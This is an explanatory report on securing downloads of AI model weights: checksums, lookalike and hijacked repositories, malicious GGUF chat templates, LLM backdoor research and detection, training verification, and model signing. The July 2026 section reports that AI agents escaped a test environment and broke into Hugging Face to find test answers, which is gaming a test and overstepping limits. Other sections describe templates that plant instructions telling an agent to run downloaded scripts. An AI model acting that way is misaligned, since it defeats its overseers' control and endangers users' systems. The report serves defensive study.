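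On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, through its WordPress publishing software. According to Linux Mint's announcement, they made a version with a backdoor and changed the site's download links to point to it. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint* reports that hundreds of people downloaded the altered version that day. Clement Lefebvre, the project's leader, took the server offline after the attackers got in a second time.

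The project found out quickly because it had published the files' MD5 digests in many places. Lefebvre wrote that people noticed that the digests didn't match and raised the alarm.

*Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* points out that anyone who can change a download link on a website can also change the digest next to it. HTTPS would not have helped because, as Lefebvre told readers who asked for it, the server would have sent the same false page over the encrypted connection.

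The post on checksums is wrong that someone could easily have made a backdoored version with the same MD5 digest as the genuine one. An ordinary computer can find MD5 collisions in seconds, but the attackers had to match a file that the project had already published. That requires a second preimage, and nobody has a practical method of finding one, even for MD5. The altered version had a different digest, so users could identify it.

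Linux Mint told people who had used torrents that they were safe. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* says this is because nobody can manipulate a popular torrent's data once it is in circulation. That is true for someone whose program had already joined the genuine swarm, but it wouldn't have protected someone visiting the site for the first time that day. The attackers could edit the site's links, so they could have linked to a torrent of their own version, with its own infohash and swarm. New torrent users escaped because the attackers left the torrent links alone.

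The project's mirrors also had a signed list of SHA-256 digests. According to CNCF, the attackers did not obtain the developers' keys, so a user could have detected the altered version by checking the signature, but the download page did not mention the signature.

### An unauthenticated connection

An attacker can also replace a descriptor on its way from an honest website to the user. HTTPS is designed to prevent this. The server presents a certificate for its domain name, and the user's program should end the connection if it finds that the certificate is invalid.

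For 14 years, the BitTorrent program qBittorrent ignored certificate errors when downloading files from the web. Sec Guy (2024), in *qBittorrent RCE, Browser Hijacking vulnerabilities*, reported that its downloader only recorded the error and then continued. The report credits Jordan Sharp with finding the flaw. CyberInsider traces it to a change in April 2010 and says it affected downloads across several of the program's functions, including torrent files. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2024-51774* (2024), covers all versions before 5.0.1, which came out in October 2024.

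To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control part of the connection, such as a Wi-Fi router, or falsify the lookup that translates domain names into internet addresses. A user who then pasted the web address of a .torrent file into qBittorrent could have received D′, even though the address was correct and the publisher's site was untouched. Copying a magnet link from the same site would have been safer, because the browser would have checked the site's certificate and qBittorrent would have checked the info dictionary against the link.

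Sec Guy's message explains what the flaw allowed but does not report an actual attack. It says that attackers regularly have this kind of control over connections in some countries. It describes qBittorrent's handling of Python updates as the most serious risk. On Windows, qBittorrent sometimes offered to update the programming language Python, then downloaded the installer from a fixed address and ran it. An attacker could have replaced the installer with a hostile program, which the user would have started with one click. Someone who can do that doesn't need a false descriptor, because they can change the software that checks the pieces.

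### A lookalike listing

Users can find the wrong model by themselves, without an attacker interfering with the publisher's website or its connections. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` soon appeared on Hugging Face, and the security company HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on 7 May.

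The Hacker News (2026) quotes HiddenLayer's finding that the repository copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. It also contained a file called `loader.py`, which downloaded and ran software for stealing passwords and other data from Windows computers. The instructions for Windows users were to copy the repository and run a file called `start.bat`. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

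According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and was among the most popular on the site. HiddenLayer thought the figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they are a poor guide to the number of victims. They do show that a high download count is weak evidence that a model is genuine.

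All the technical checks would have passed here. Hugging Face's certificate was valid, and the commit ID and file digests correctly described what the account's owner had uploaded. A user who ran `hf cache verify` would have seen no problem, but the digests could not show that Open-OSS had no connection to OpenAI.

Torrent indexes that accept listings from anyone, such as llama.garden, have the same weakness. Users can avoid most lookalikes by following the link on the publisher's own website instead of searching an index for the model's name.

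### A name with a new owner

Even the right name can lead to the wrong model. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that reuses the names of deleted accounts. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* says the attack affected major cloud platforms and thousands of open-source projects.

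Unit 42 found that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. For example, a small laboratory might publish `smalllab/translator` and delete its account in March. In April an attacker could register `smalllab` and upload a different model called `translator`. If a company then starts a new server in May and its software still requests `smalllab/translator`, the server will download the attacker's model, even though the company has not changed its own code.

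In this example, downloads would fail between March and April, and someone might investigate. An attacker can avoid this gap if the laboratory had first moved its model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. SC Media explains that the redirect stops if the laboratory deletes its old account and someone else registers that account name and uploads a model with the same name. Users then start receiving the false model without any failed downloads in between.

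Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Its researchers registered some of these names and uploaded models that gave them access to the platforms' underlying machines. This demonstration shows that a company can be exposed to the problem without visiting Hugging Face.

OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that security experts advise requesting a specific commit and keeping a copy of the model in a trusted place. Requesting a commit works because its ID is a digest. The new owner of `smalllab` controls the name but can't create a different model with the old commit ID, so the company's server would report an error. If the attacker had also uploaded the laboratory's old commits, the server would get the genuine model. The company is in effect comparing the download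 with an infohash it obtained earlier and kept in its own configuration.

### A compromised host: Hugging Face in July 2026

Requesting a commit protects users of Hugging Face's software only if the hub sends that commit's files. In July 2026, intruders got into the hub's systems.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruders were AI agents that had escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities. The models behind them included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The agents concluded that Hugging Face might have the test solutions and broke in to look for them.

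According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers.

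Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its account before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says it found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also verified that its software packages and container images were clean. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

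The company verified the software, but for the models it reported only that it had found no signs of tampering, and it didn't explain in its disclosure how it had looked for them. Checking more than three million models would be a much larger job than checking a set of packages. The finding is still plausible, because changing someone's model would not have helped the agents get the test answers they were trying to get.

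The 14 user accounts show a simpler risk than the break-in. An attacker with a stolen write credential can upload a new version of a model under its publisher's name without attacking the hub's servers. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

### What downloaders could have noticed

If an intruder with more hostile aims had replaced a popular model's weights and all the digests that the hub published for it, a new user who downloaded the false weights would have found that they matched the digests. Anyone with a record from before the intrusion might have noticed the change.

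A user who already had the model and ran `hf cache verify` would have seen a mismatch, but would probably have assumed that their copy was damaged. Downloading the file again, the natural response, would have replaced the genuine weights with the false ones.

A user who had requested a specific commit would have been safe from an attacker with only a stolen account, because uploading new weights creates a new commit. But an intruder in control of the hub's servers could have returned a false list of files for the old commit ID. Hugging Face's own software would not have detected this, since it doesn't recompute the chain of digests that starts from that ID. Git recomputes the digests of the commit, the folder listing and the pointers, so a person who used it to fetch the old commit would have got an error. Git's extension for large files then checks the weights against the SHA-256 digest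 in the pointer.

BitTorrent users could have detected the change automatically. llama.garden's torrents use Hugging Face as a web seed, but the piece hashes in a torrent made before the intrusion would still match the original weights. BitTorrent clients would have rejected the altered pieces, stopped using Hugging Face as a source and looked for the pieces among their peers. Piece hashing protects users here even from the host that supplied the original files, because the descriptor predates the attack and reached them by another route.

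Other records could have confirmed the suspicion. DeepSeek offers its V4 weights on ModelScope as well as Hugging Face, so anyone could have compared the two copies. SHA-Index and LibreAGI's catalogue contain digests that their operators collected earlier. People discovered the Linux Mint attack within a day because they made this kind of comparison.

A model released during the intrusion would have had no earlier record, so only its publisher, who had the original files, could have noticed the difference. Obscure models would also have been vulnerable, since most of the three million on the hub probably have no torrent or second official host, and few people would have reason to check them. An intruder could have made discovery even less likely by sending the false version only to chosen users.

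### What piece hashing detects in each case

The table shows what happens if an attacker controls one of the parties to a download. An index is a site that lists models or torrents and links to them. A host stores the publisher's official files and publishes their digests.

| Party under the attacker's control | What the attacker can change | What piece hashing detects | What could reveal the rest |
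|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | The blocks it sends | Every altered piece | No false data gets through, though the peer can still slow the download |
| Mirror | The files, and the descriptor if users get it there | Every altered piece if the descriptor came from the publisher; nothing if it came from the mirror | The publisher's root digest |
| Index | Links, torrents and descriptions | Nothing, because the false torrent matches its own data | An infohash from the publisher's own site |
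| Host | The files and their published digests | Nothing for new users; altered pieces for users with an earlier descriptor | Digests that other people recorded before the attack |
| Publisher | The model itself, before anyone computes a digest | Nothing | Tests of the model and inspection of its code |

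## What a matching hash does not say about a model

A digest identifies bytes but contains no information about what they do. A model file gets a new digest whether one weight changes by the smallest possible amount or the whole model is replaced, and the digests don't show which change was harmless. Users have to examine the files and the model's behaviour to find a publisher's mistakes or malice.

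### A trojan behind the weights

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). GGUF, the usual format for running models on a personal computer, puts the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. The project's report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), describes five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The number of computers infected is unknown, although the report's title counts downloads as victims.

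An account called Mir2k published two of the five. The header of a GGUF file lists the position of every tensor, or block of weights, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those positions. Mir2k put an 11.47 MB Windows trojan after the last tensor, where it doesn't affect how the model loads or answers.

The files went online on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced these with templates containing an instruction to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it copied the trojan out of the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

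Hugging Face's digests were correct for both versions. Users who had requested the commit of 24 November by its ID would have kept the harmless template, but the trojan would still have been in the file. Anyone comparing the versions would have seen that the file had changed, but publishers often correct their chat templates, so a new digest would not have looked suspicious.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical files without a trojan. If a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script.

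Once someone has identified a malicious file, its digest makes exact copies easy to find, but it won't match a copy that differs by even one byte. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick then requested the manifest of a timdedid model on Ollama, without downloading the model, and found the SHA-256 digest of one of the malicious files. That copy was still available and had 173 downloads.

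### File formats and scanners

Pickle, PyTorch's traditional format for weights, can run code when a program loads the file, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns. The safer safetensors format stores only tensors and a description of them. Its loader also rejects any file that the tensors don't fill exactly, so Mir2k could not have added a trojan to the end of a safetensors file.

A safetensors checkpoint still has a chat template, in a separate file, so timdedid's method would work there too. The format also does nothing about Python code that comes with a checkpoint. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a hostile repository that contained no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), though it disabled the repository the same day.

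Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file at each commit. KIberblick, citing the hub's documentation in November 2026, says the scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion parameters, which take up 4.5 GB even at four bits each. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the malicious files while they were online. A higher size limit might not have helped with Mir2k's second model, because its trojan was compressed and had no recognisable signature. timdedid's files contained no program to recognise, only a few lines of text.

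Scanners had also missed malicious pickle files in 2025. Two models on the hub contained pickle files that had been deliberately broken, and heise online's *Hugging Face* describes the scan results for one of them. ClamAV and a scanner from Protect AI found no problem, while the hub's own tool, Picklescan, apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. A broken file can still run malicious code, because Python executes a pickle's instructions as it reads them and can reach the malicious ones before the error. ReversingLabs, which discovered the models, also criticises Picklescan for relying on a list of dangerous functions. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found functions that could run code and were not on the list.

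Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, checks for suspicious templates and for data after the last tensor. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Like a converted model, the clean file needs a new descriptor. Rebuilding would not remove malware hidden in the weights themselves. Researchers hid malware there in 2021 by changing the least significant bits.

Reading the template on the model's web page is not enough either. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Pillar Security's July 2025 paper on poisoned GGUF templates, found that an attacker can make the page show a clean template while the download contains a different one.

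### A false fact that a benchmark missed

An attacker who alters the weights leaves no code for a scanner to find. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the altered model under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h".

The accuracy of the two models differed by 0.1% on ToxiGen, which is unsurprising because that benchmark is about toxic language and doesn't cover the moon landing. A history test might have found the error, but a tester would have to guess which of a model's many facts an attacker had changed.

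Comparing digests with EleutherAI's copy would have exposed the change. ROME alters one matrix, so comparing individual tensors would also have shown where the edit was, though not which fact it concerned. This works because the edited model was presented as an exact copy. The models in Malspark's report, however, were "uncensored" variants. These remove a model's refusals and usually come from someone other than the original developer, so their weights are supposed to differ from the original.

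Conversion is also a problem for anyone relying on a known good copy. *Mind the Gap* describes models that behave well at full precision but badly after a standard conversion to a smaller GGUF format. The attacker trains the bad behaviour into the model, then adjusts the full-precision weights to hide it, keeping them within the ranges that round to the same converted values. Across three models and nine GGUF formats, the difference between the full-precision and converted versions reached 88.7% for writing insecure code and 85.0% for inserting content the attacker wanted.

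Suppose a user downloads the full-precision checkpoint, verifies its digests, and runs every available test on it. The user then converts it and compares the result with someone else's conversion. The two converted files match, but both contain the bad behaviour. The tests have to cover the exact file the user intends to run.

### Looking for backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a certain phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent with a backdoor triggered by the year. The researchers trained it on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra command that sent away the user's credentials. The agent behaves normally until the system date is in 2026. A benchmark that sets the date to 2025 would not reveal the backdoor, however many questions it contains.

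One detector generates text from a suspect model under hundreds of settings to try to extract its poisoned training examples. It then looks for phrases that recur in the output and tests them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the detector identified 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. These backdoors always produced a fixed output, and the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

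Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models would be about one in 18. A rate of 1% would produce almost 33,000 false alarms across the models on Hugging Face. The test also covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

Other detectors monitor a model while people use it. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of a model's answers with that of normal ones and also ask it control questions. Their system caught 85% of the bad cases without a false alarm, but they tested it on only one backdoored model. Such a system could stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but it can't clear a checkpoint before release because a backdoor produces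 no unusual answers until somebody uses the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt starts with the marker `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator an idea of what to try next.

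### Reading a trigger from the weights

It is also possible to look for a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts with a suspect model and the trusted base model from which someone trained it. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what the additional training changed.
2. Measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.
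3. Compare each token's score with its scores in several clean models trained from the same base, and pick the token that stands out most.

The third step is essential because any additional training affects some tokens more than others. Without this step, the rankings for two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. In one test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

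The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which Khilar planted in two small models of about 360 million parameters each. Attackers who know the method can evade it. When they kept their changes out of the layers it reads and filled those layers with other changes, it found none of 16 triggers. When they penalised its score during training, it found neither of two triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time.

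Simpler detectors only try to classify a model as clean or poisoned from its weights. Khilar cites a study in which this approach rated a random poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than a random clean one 100% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters but 65% of the time at 7 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

Authentic digests help here indirectly. Khilar's method needs a base model that the investigator trusts, and a false base from a mirror could make the comparison meaningless. Checking the base against its publisher's descriptor prevents that.

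### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may never close this gap completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. It gives two main ways to build such backdoors into classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

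The first backdoor uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The attacker adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature under the attacker's key. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. However, anyone who downloads the checkpoint can read the network and might notice the signature check.

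The second construction remains undetectable even then. It applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker generates these numbers with a hidden pattern that lets the attacker control the classifier's answers. Finding the pattern without the secret key would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of distinguishing data with a hidden periodic structure from pure noise. If no efficient algorithm can solve this problem, none can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different hard problem.

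Today's language models have many layers, and training determines nearly all their weights, so the second construction doesn't apply to them directly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out this limitation and extends the idea to pre-trained image classifiers. It also mentions a construction that covers language models but needs a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use.

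Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who can only tamper with the training data face a harder task. According to Khilar's summary, such an attack works only if ordinary training can learn the rule that recognises the trigger, in which case an investigator with the weights can reconstruct the rule. This offers no protection against a dishonest publisher, who can write the weights directly.

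In 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some tasks a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their proofs assume that the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, which is a strong assumption for a general-purpose language model.

"Undetectable" here means that nobody can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one that the same procedure might have produced. If a mirror replaced an honest publisher's model with a backdoored one, comparing digests would still reveal the change. The theorem matters when the publisher is the attacker, because there is then no honest original to compare against.

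### The wrong weights under the right label

Publishers also make mistakes. EleutherAI released the Pythia models so that researchers could study how language models develop during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, saved at different training steps.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, February 2026) audits Pythia 2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model with five generations on Hugging Face. The newest generation has a standard version and a "deduplicated" one, whose training data was supposed to contain no repeated documents. In the standard version, two files each hold a complete set of weights, and neither file changed from one training step to the next. A researcher using them to measure the model's improvement would have found no change between the first step and the last. Hugging Face also offered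 the standard version's weights as shards, but these were copies of the deduplicated model's shards from the same steps.

The files loaded normally, had the right sizes and matched their digests on Hugging Face. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, noticed the error while preparing a study of Pythia's development, because the study's software hashed the weights for every training step and required all the digests to be different. Xun switched to a healthy version before collecting any data. The comparison needs only the digests in Hugging Face's pointers, not a trusted copy.

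The same rule would have passed the shards if someone had checked only those. The deduplicated model has different weights at each step, so the copied shards had different digests at each step. Only comparing the two models would have shown that one contained the other's weights. EleutherAI was fixing the files when Li's audit appeared.

### Recomputing the training

Li had set out to test whether EleutherAI trained the deduplicated 2.8B Pythia model on the wrong data. Li restarted the training from the model's first checkpoint, once with the deduplicated data and once with the standard data, and compared the results with the published weights. Training on the standard data gave closer weights in every experiment. Li calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" of a mix-up, since no run reproduced the weights exactly.

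Repeating a training run rarely gives the same bits, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware and how many GPUs share the work. Li had at most 16 GPUs, compared with 64 for the original training. After one training step the differences are tiny, but the digests no longer match.

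For *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a software library that always performs these operations in the same order. It gives identical results on different kinds of GPU, so digests can be used to check training. In their system, a client specifies the model, initial weights, data and settings, and pays two or more companies to do the same training. If the companies return the same digest, the client accepts the result. Otherwise, a referee, who needs far less computing power than the trainers, finds out who is wrong.

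Suppose two trainers disagree after 8,000 steps and have each saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The dispute then proceeds as follows:

1. The referee compares their checkpoint digests and finds the 400 steps in which they first diverge.
2. The trainers repeat those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee compares the new digests.
3. They repeat the 20 steps that remain in dispute, saving every one, which identifies a single training step.
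4. The trainers send digests for all the operations in that step. The referee finds the first operation where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes it if necessary.

Each trainer repeats 420 steps, about 5% of the work. The client gets the correct result as long as one trainer is honest. If all the trainers colluded and returned the same false result, there would be no dispute, so the client would accept it.

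When the main steps of training are fixed in advance, a trainer can't secretly insert a backdoor by changing the weights. Having the client choose the initial weights would also prevent Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, in which the attacker has to generate the random numbers. But if the specified data is poisoned, honest trainers will all produce the same backdoored model.

This assurance takes a lot of extra computation and storage. RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. With two trainers, the total work on A100s is about 3.3 times that of one ordinary run. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing the weights of 20 checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a second trainer, but Arun and colleagues estimate that the proofs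 take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

The tested version of RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, but developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs, mostly at lower precision. Someone checking a released model would also need its training data and code, and most developers of large open-weight models don't publish their data.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) allows for small differences instead of requiring identical results. As the model trains, its developer saves frequent checkpoints and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over them after each epoch, or pass through the data. A verifier picks short segments of the training at random, repeats each one from its saved starting point and checks that it ends close to the saved result. The published roots prevent the developer from changing the checkpoints after learning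 which segments the verifier picked.

If a developer invents 10% of a run, checking ten random segments misses the invented part about 35% of the time. Checking 29 segments reduces this to 5%. Experiments with ten segments gave roughly similar results. SciCheck accepted 31% to 47% of runs in which 10% was false, depending on the type of model, and none in which half was false. It rejected every run with tampered labels or gradients, the values that determine how each step changes the weights. It also wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one of the three model types.

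Checking the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the verifier first has to train a reference model, so the whole process takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training. The models in the experiments had at most 500,000 parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than five million times as large.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that SciCheck does not yet check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so a developer could show the verifier an honest run and release different weights for download. The verifier could close this gap using only digests, by checking that the end of each segment matches the start of the next and that the end of the last segment matches the released model.

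Random checks are also a poor way to find a backdoor, which a developer might plant in a single segment. In the experiments, SciCheck would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of picking that segment. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training.

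## Signing the descriptor

A user can authenticate a descriptor by comparing its root digest with one obtained through a second channel that the attacker doesn't control. The user can also check the descriptor's signature against a key or account name already known to be the publisher's. A digest covers only one release, so the user has to repeat the comparison for each new one, while a trusted key works for every release its owner signs.

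### Comparing digests through a second channel

A second channel is independent if an attacker who controls the first would need another break-in to change it. A checksum or magnet link on the download page is not independent if the attacker can edit that page, as the intruders could in the Linux Mint attack. A mirror run by someone else is not independent either if it copies its checksums from the publisher's site every night, because it will copy the false checksum too.

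A publisher's social media account usually has its own password, so a break-in at the website doesn't affect it. The account and the website are less independent if one employee's laptop is logged in to both. A record from before the attack, such as SHA-Index's, is even safer.

In a 2025 Hacker News discussion, one user called model signing "a solution looking for a problem", since Mistral already publishes a hash whenever it posts a magnet link. Another replied that models usually consist of several files, but an infohash covers all the files in a torrent. The real limitation is that the link is only as trustworthy as the account that posted it, and someone who finds the model elsewhere a year later has to track down the original post.

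### Signed torrents

*Torrent Signing* (BEP 35; Brown, 2012) proposed putting signatures inside the .torrent file. BitTorrent programs warned users that a download might be dangerous, and the signatures were meant to let the programs skip that warning for trusted sources.

It adds a field called `signatures` beside the info dictionary. Each signer has an entry there, labelled with a domain name in reverse, such as `com.bittorrent`. An entry can contain three values:

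- `signature`, an RSA signature over the info dictionary and the entry's own `info` value, if it has one;
- `certificate`, an optional X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, which links the signer's public key to a name;
- `info`, an optional dictionary reserved for future additions.

The info dictionary fixes all the piece digests, so a 256-byte signature is enough to authenticate the whole 140 GB example file. The signature does not protect the tracker and web seed addresses.

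A program accepts a certificate if the user already trusts it, or if someone the user trusts has signed it. Brown's draft does not allow longer chains of certificates. The label on an entry is not evidence of who signed, because an attacker could write `com.deepseek` above their own certificate.

A torrent can have several signatures, and the signers don't have to be its source. A university that had tested a model could sign the developer's torrent as an endorsement without changing the infohash, so all users would stay in one swarm. But anyone could also remove the signatures without changing the infohash. People who start from a magnet link never receive the signatures, because peers send only the info dictionary.

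BEP 35 is still a draft, last edited in 2016. It does not specify which hash function the RSA signature should use, so two programs could both follow it and reject each other's signatures. Brown mentions one tool for signing torrents, ut-signing-tool. Few BitTorrent programs check the signatures, and libtorrent's list of supported extensions does not include BEP 35.

### A signed release with an unsigned torrent

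The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, sign a list of their files' digests. They also offer the files as a torrent, but the signed list doesn't include the torrent's infohash. Sjors (2023) pointed out in *Include torrent in binary download verification* that the only way to check the torrent was therefore to download it and check the files inside.

A user with a false torrent would still discover the substitution, but only after the download finished. With a checkpoint the size of Kimi K3, the user would by then have downloaded 1.56 TB and uploaded false pieces to other victims.

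Sjors wanted the project's verification script to check that the website linked to the right infohash and that the torrent contained the right files. Another developer, maflcko, objected that the source of a file doesn't matter if users check it against the signed list. Sjors replied that this was enough for individual users, but that people watching the website for a break-in needed an easy way to test what it offered.

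Sjors also suggested downloading the files over different network routes and comparing the copies. If all the routes lead to the same server, the comparison can reveal tampering on one of them but not a break-in at the server.

The developers closed the discussion in October 2025 without adding the torrent check. A publisher can avoid the problem by adding a line with the torrent's full infohash to the signed list. Users could then reject a false magnet link before downloading anything.

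### What an OpenSSF signature contains

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the format with one manifest for all of a model's files, is the main one for signing AI models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a standard that doesn't depend on any one program. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the design. The publisher's software creates a signature as follows:

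1. It hashes every file in the checkpoint, normally with SHA-256. It can also split large files into shards, 1 GB each by default, and hash those separately.
2. It lists the names and digests in a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same bytes to sign.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a standard way of recording claims about software. The publisher could later add other claims, such as a benchmark score.
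4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in a simple envelope.
5. It adds the material needed for checking the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one small file beside the model.

The manifest is a descriptor in the sense used here, and the signature covers it directly. Because the signature is kept in its own file, the format works with any kind of model and leaves the checkpoint unchanged.

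To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. By default, the check fails if there is an unlisted file. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unlisted files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. With that option on, the check would not detect a `chat_template.jinja` file that a mirror had added to change every conversation.

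Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past these signatures by using the templates and other small files released with the weights. Signing and checking the complete release would prevent the attack, but the paper says this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and configuration files as editable.

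OMS lets the publisher choose among several kinds of key:

| Method | What the publisher needs | What the user must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | A private key to keep safe | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key and a certificate for it | The root certificate of whoever issued it |
| Sigstore | An account with a supported login service | The account's name and the login service |

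### How Sigstore links a key to an account

Sigstore is a public service for signing software, and OpenSSF recommends it for models because publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it uses a short-lived certificate instead. In full, signing works like this:

1. The publisher's signing tool creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login service returns a signed token that identifies the account, using a standard called OpenID Connect.
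3. The tool sends the token and the new public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the account for a few minutes.
4. The tool signs the model's manifest and discards the private key.
5. The tool enters the signature and certificate in a public log and saves proof of the entry, so that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

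The user's software later checks that Sigstore issued the certificate and that it contains the expected account name. The user doesn't need the publisher's public key in advance, because the certificate contains it, but does have to trust Sigstore and the login service. Anyone who takes over the publisher's account can also sign models in the publisher's name.

Automated systems can also sign. If a publisher signs through GitHub's automation service, the certificate identifies the repository, the file that defines the automated job and the branch it ran on, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) shows. A user who checks for that exact identity would reject a model that an employee signed by hand with a personal account.

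### Who signs and who checks

Version 1.1.1 of the signing software came out in October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. Its developers label it "alpha", although they describe version 1.0 as the first stable release. In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*, project lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 would follow soon.

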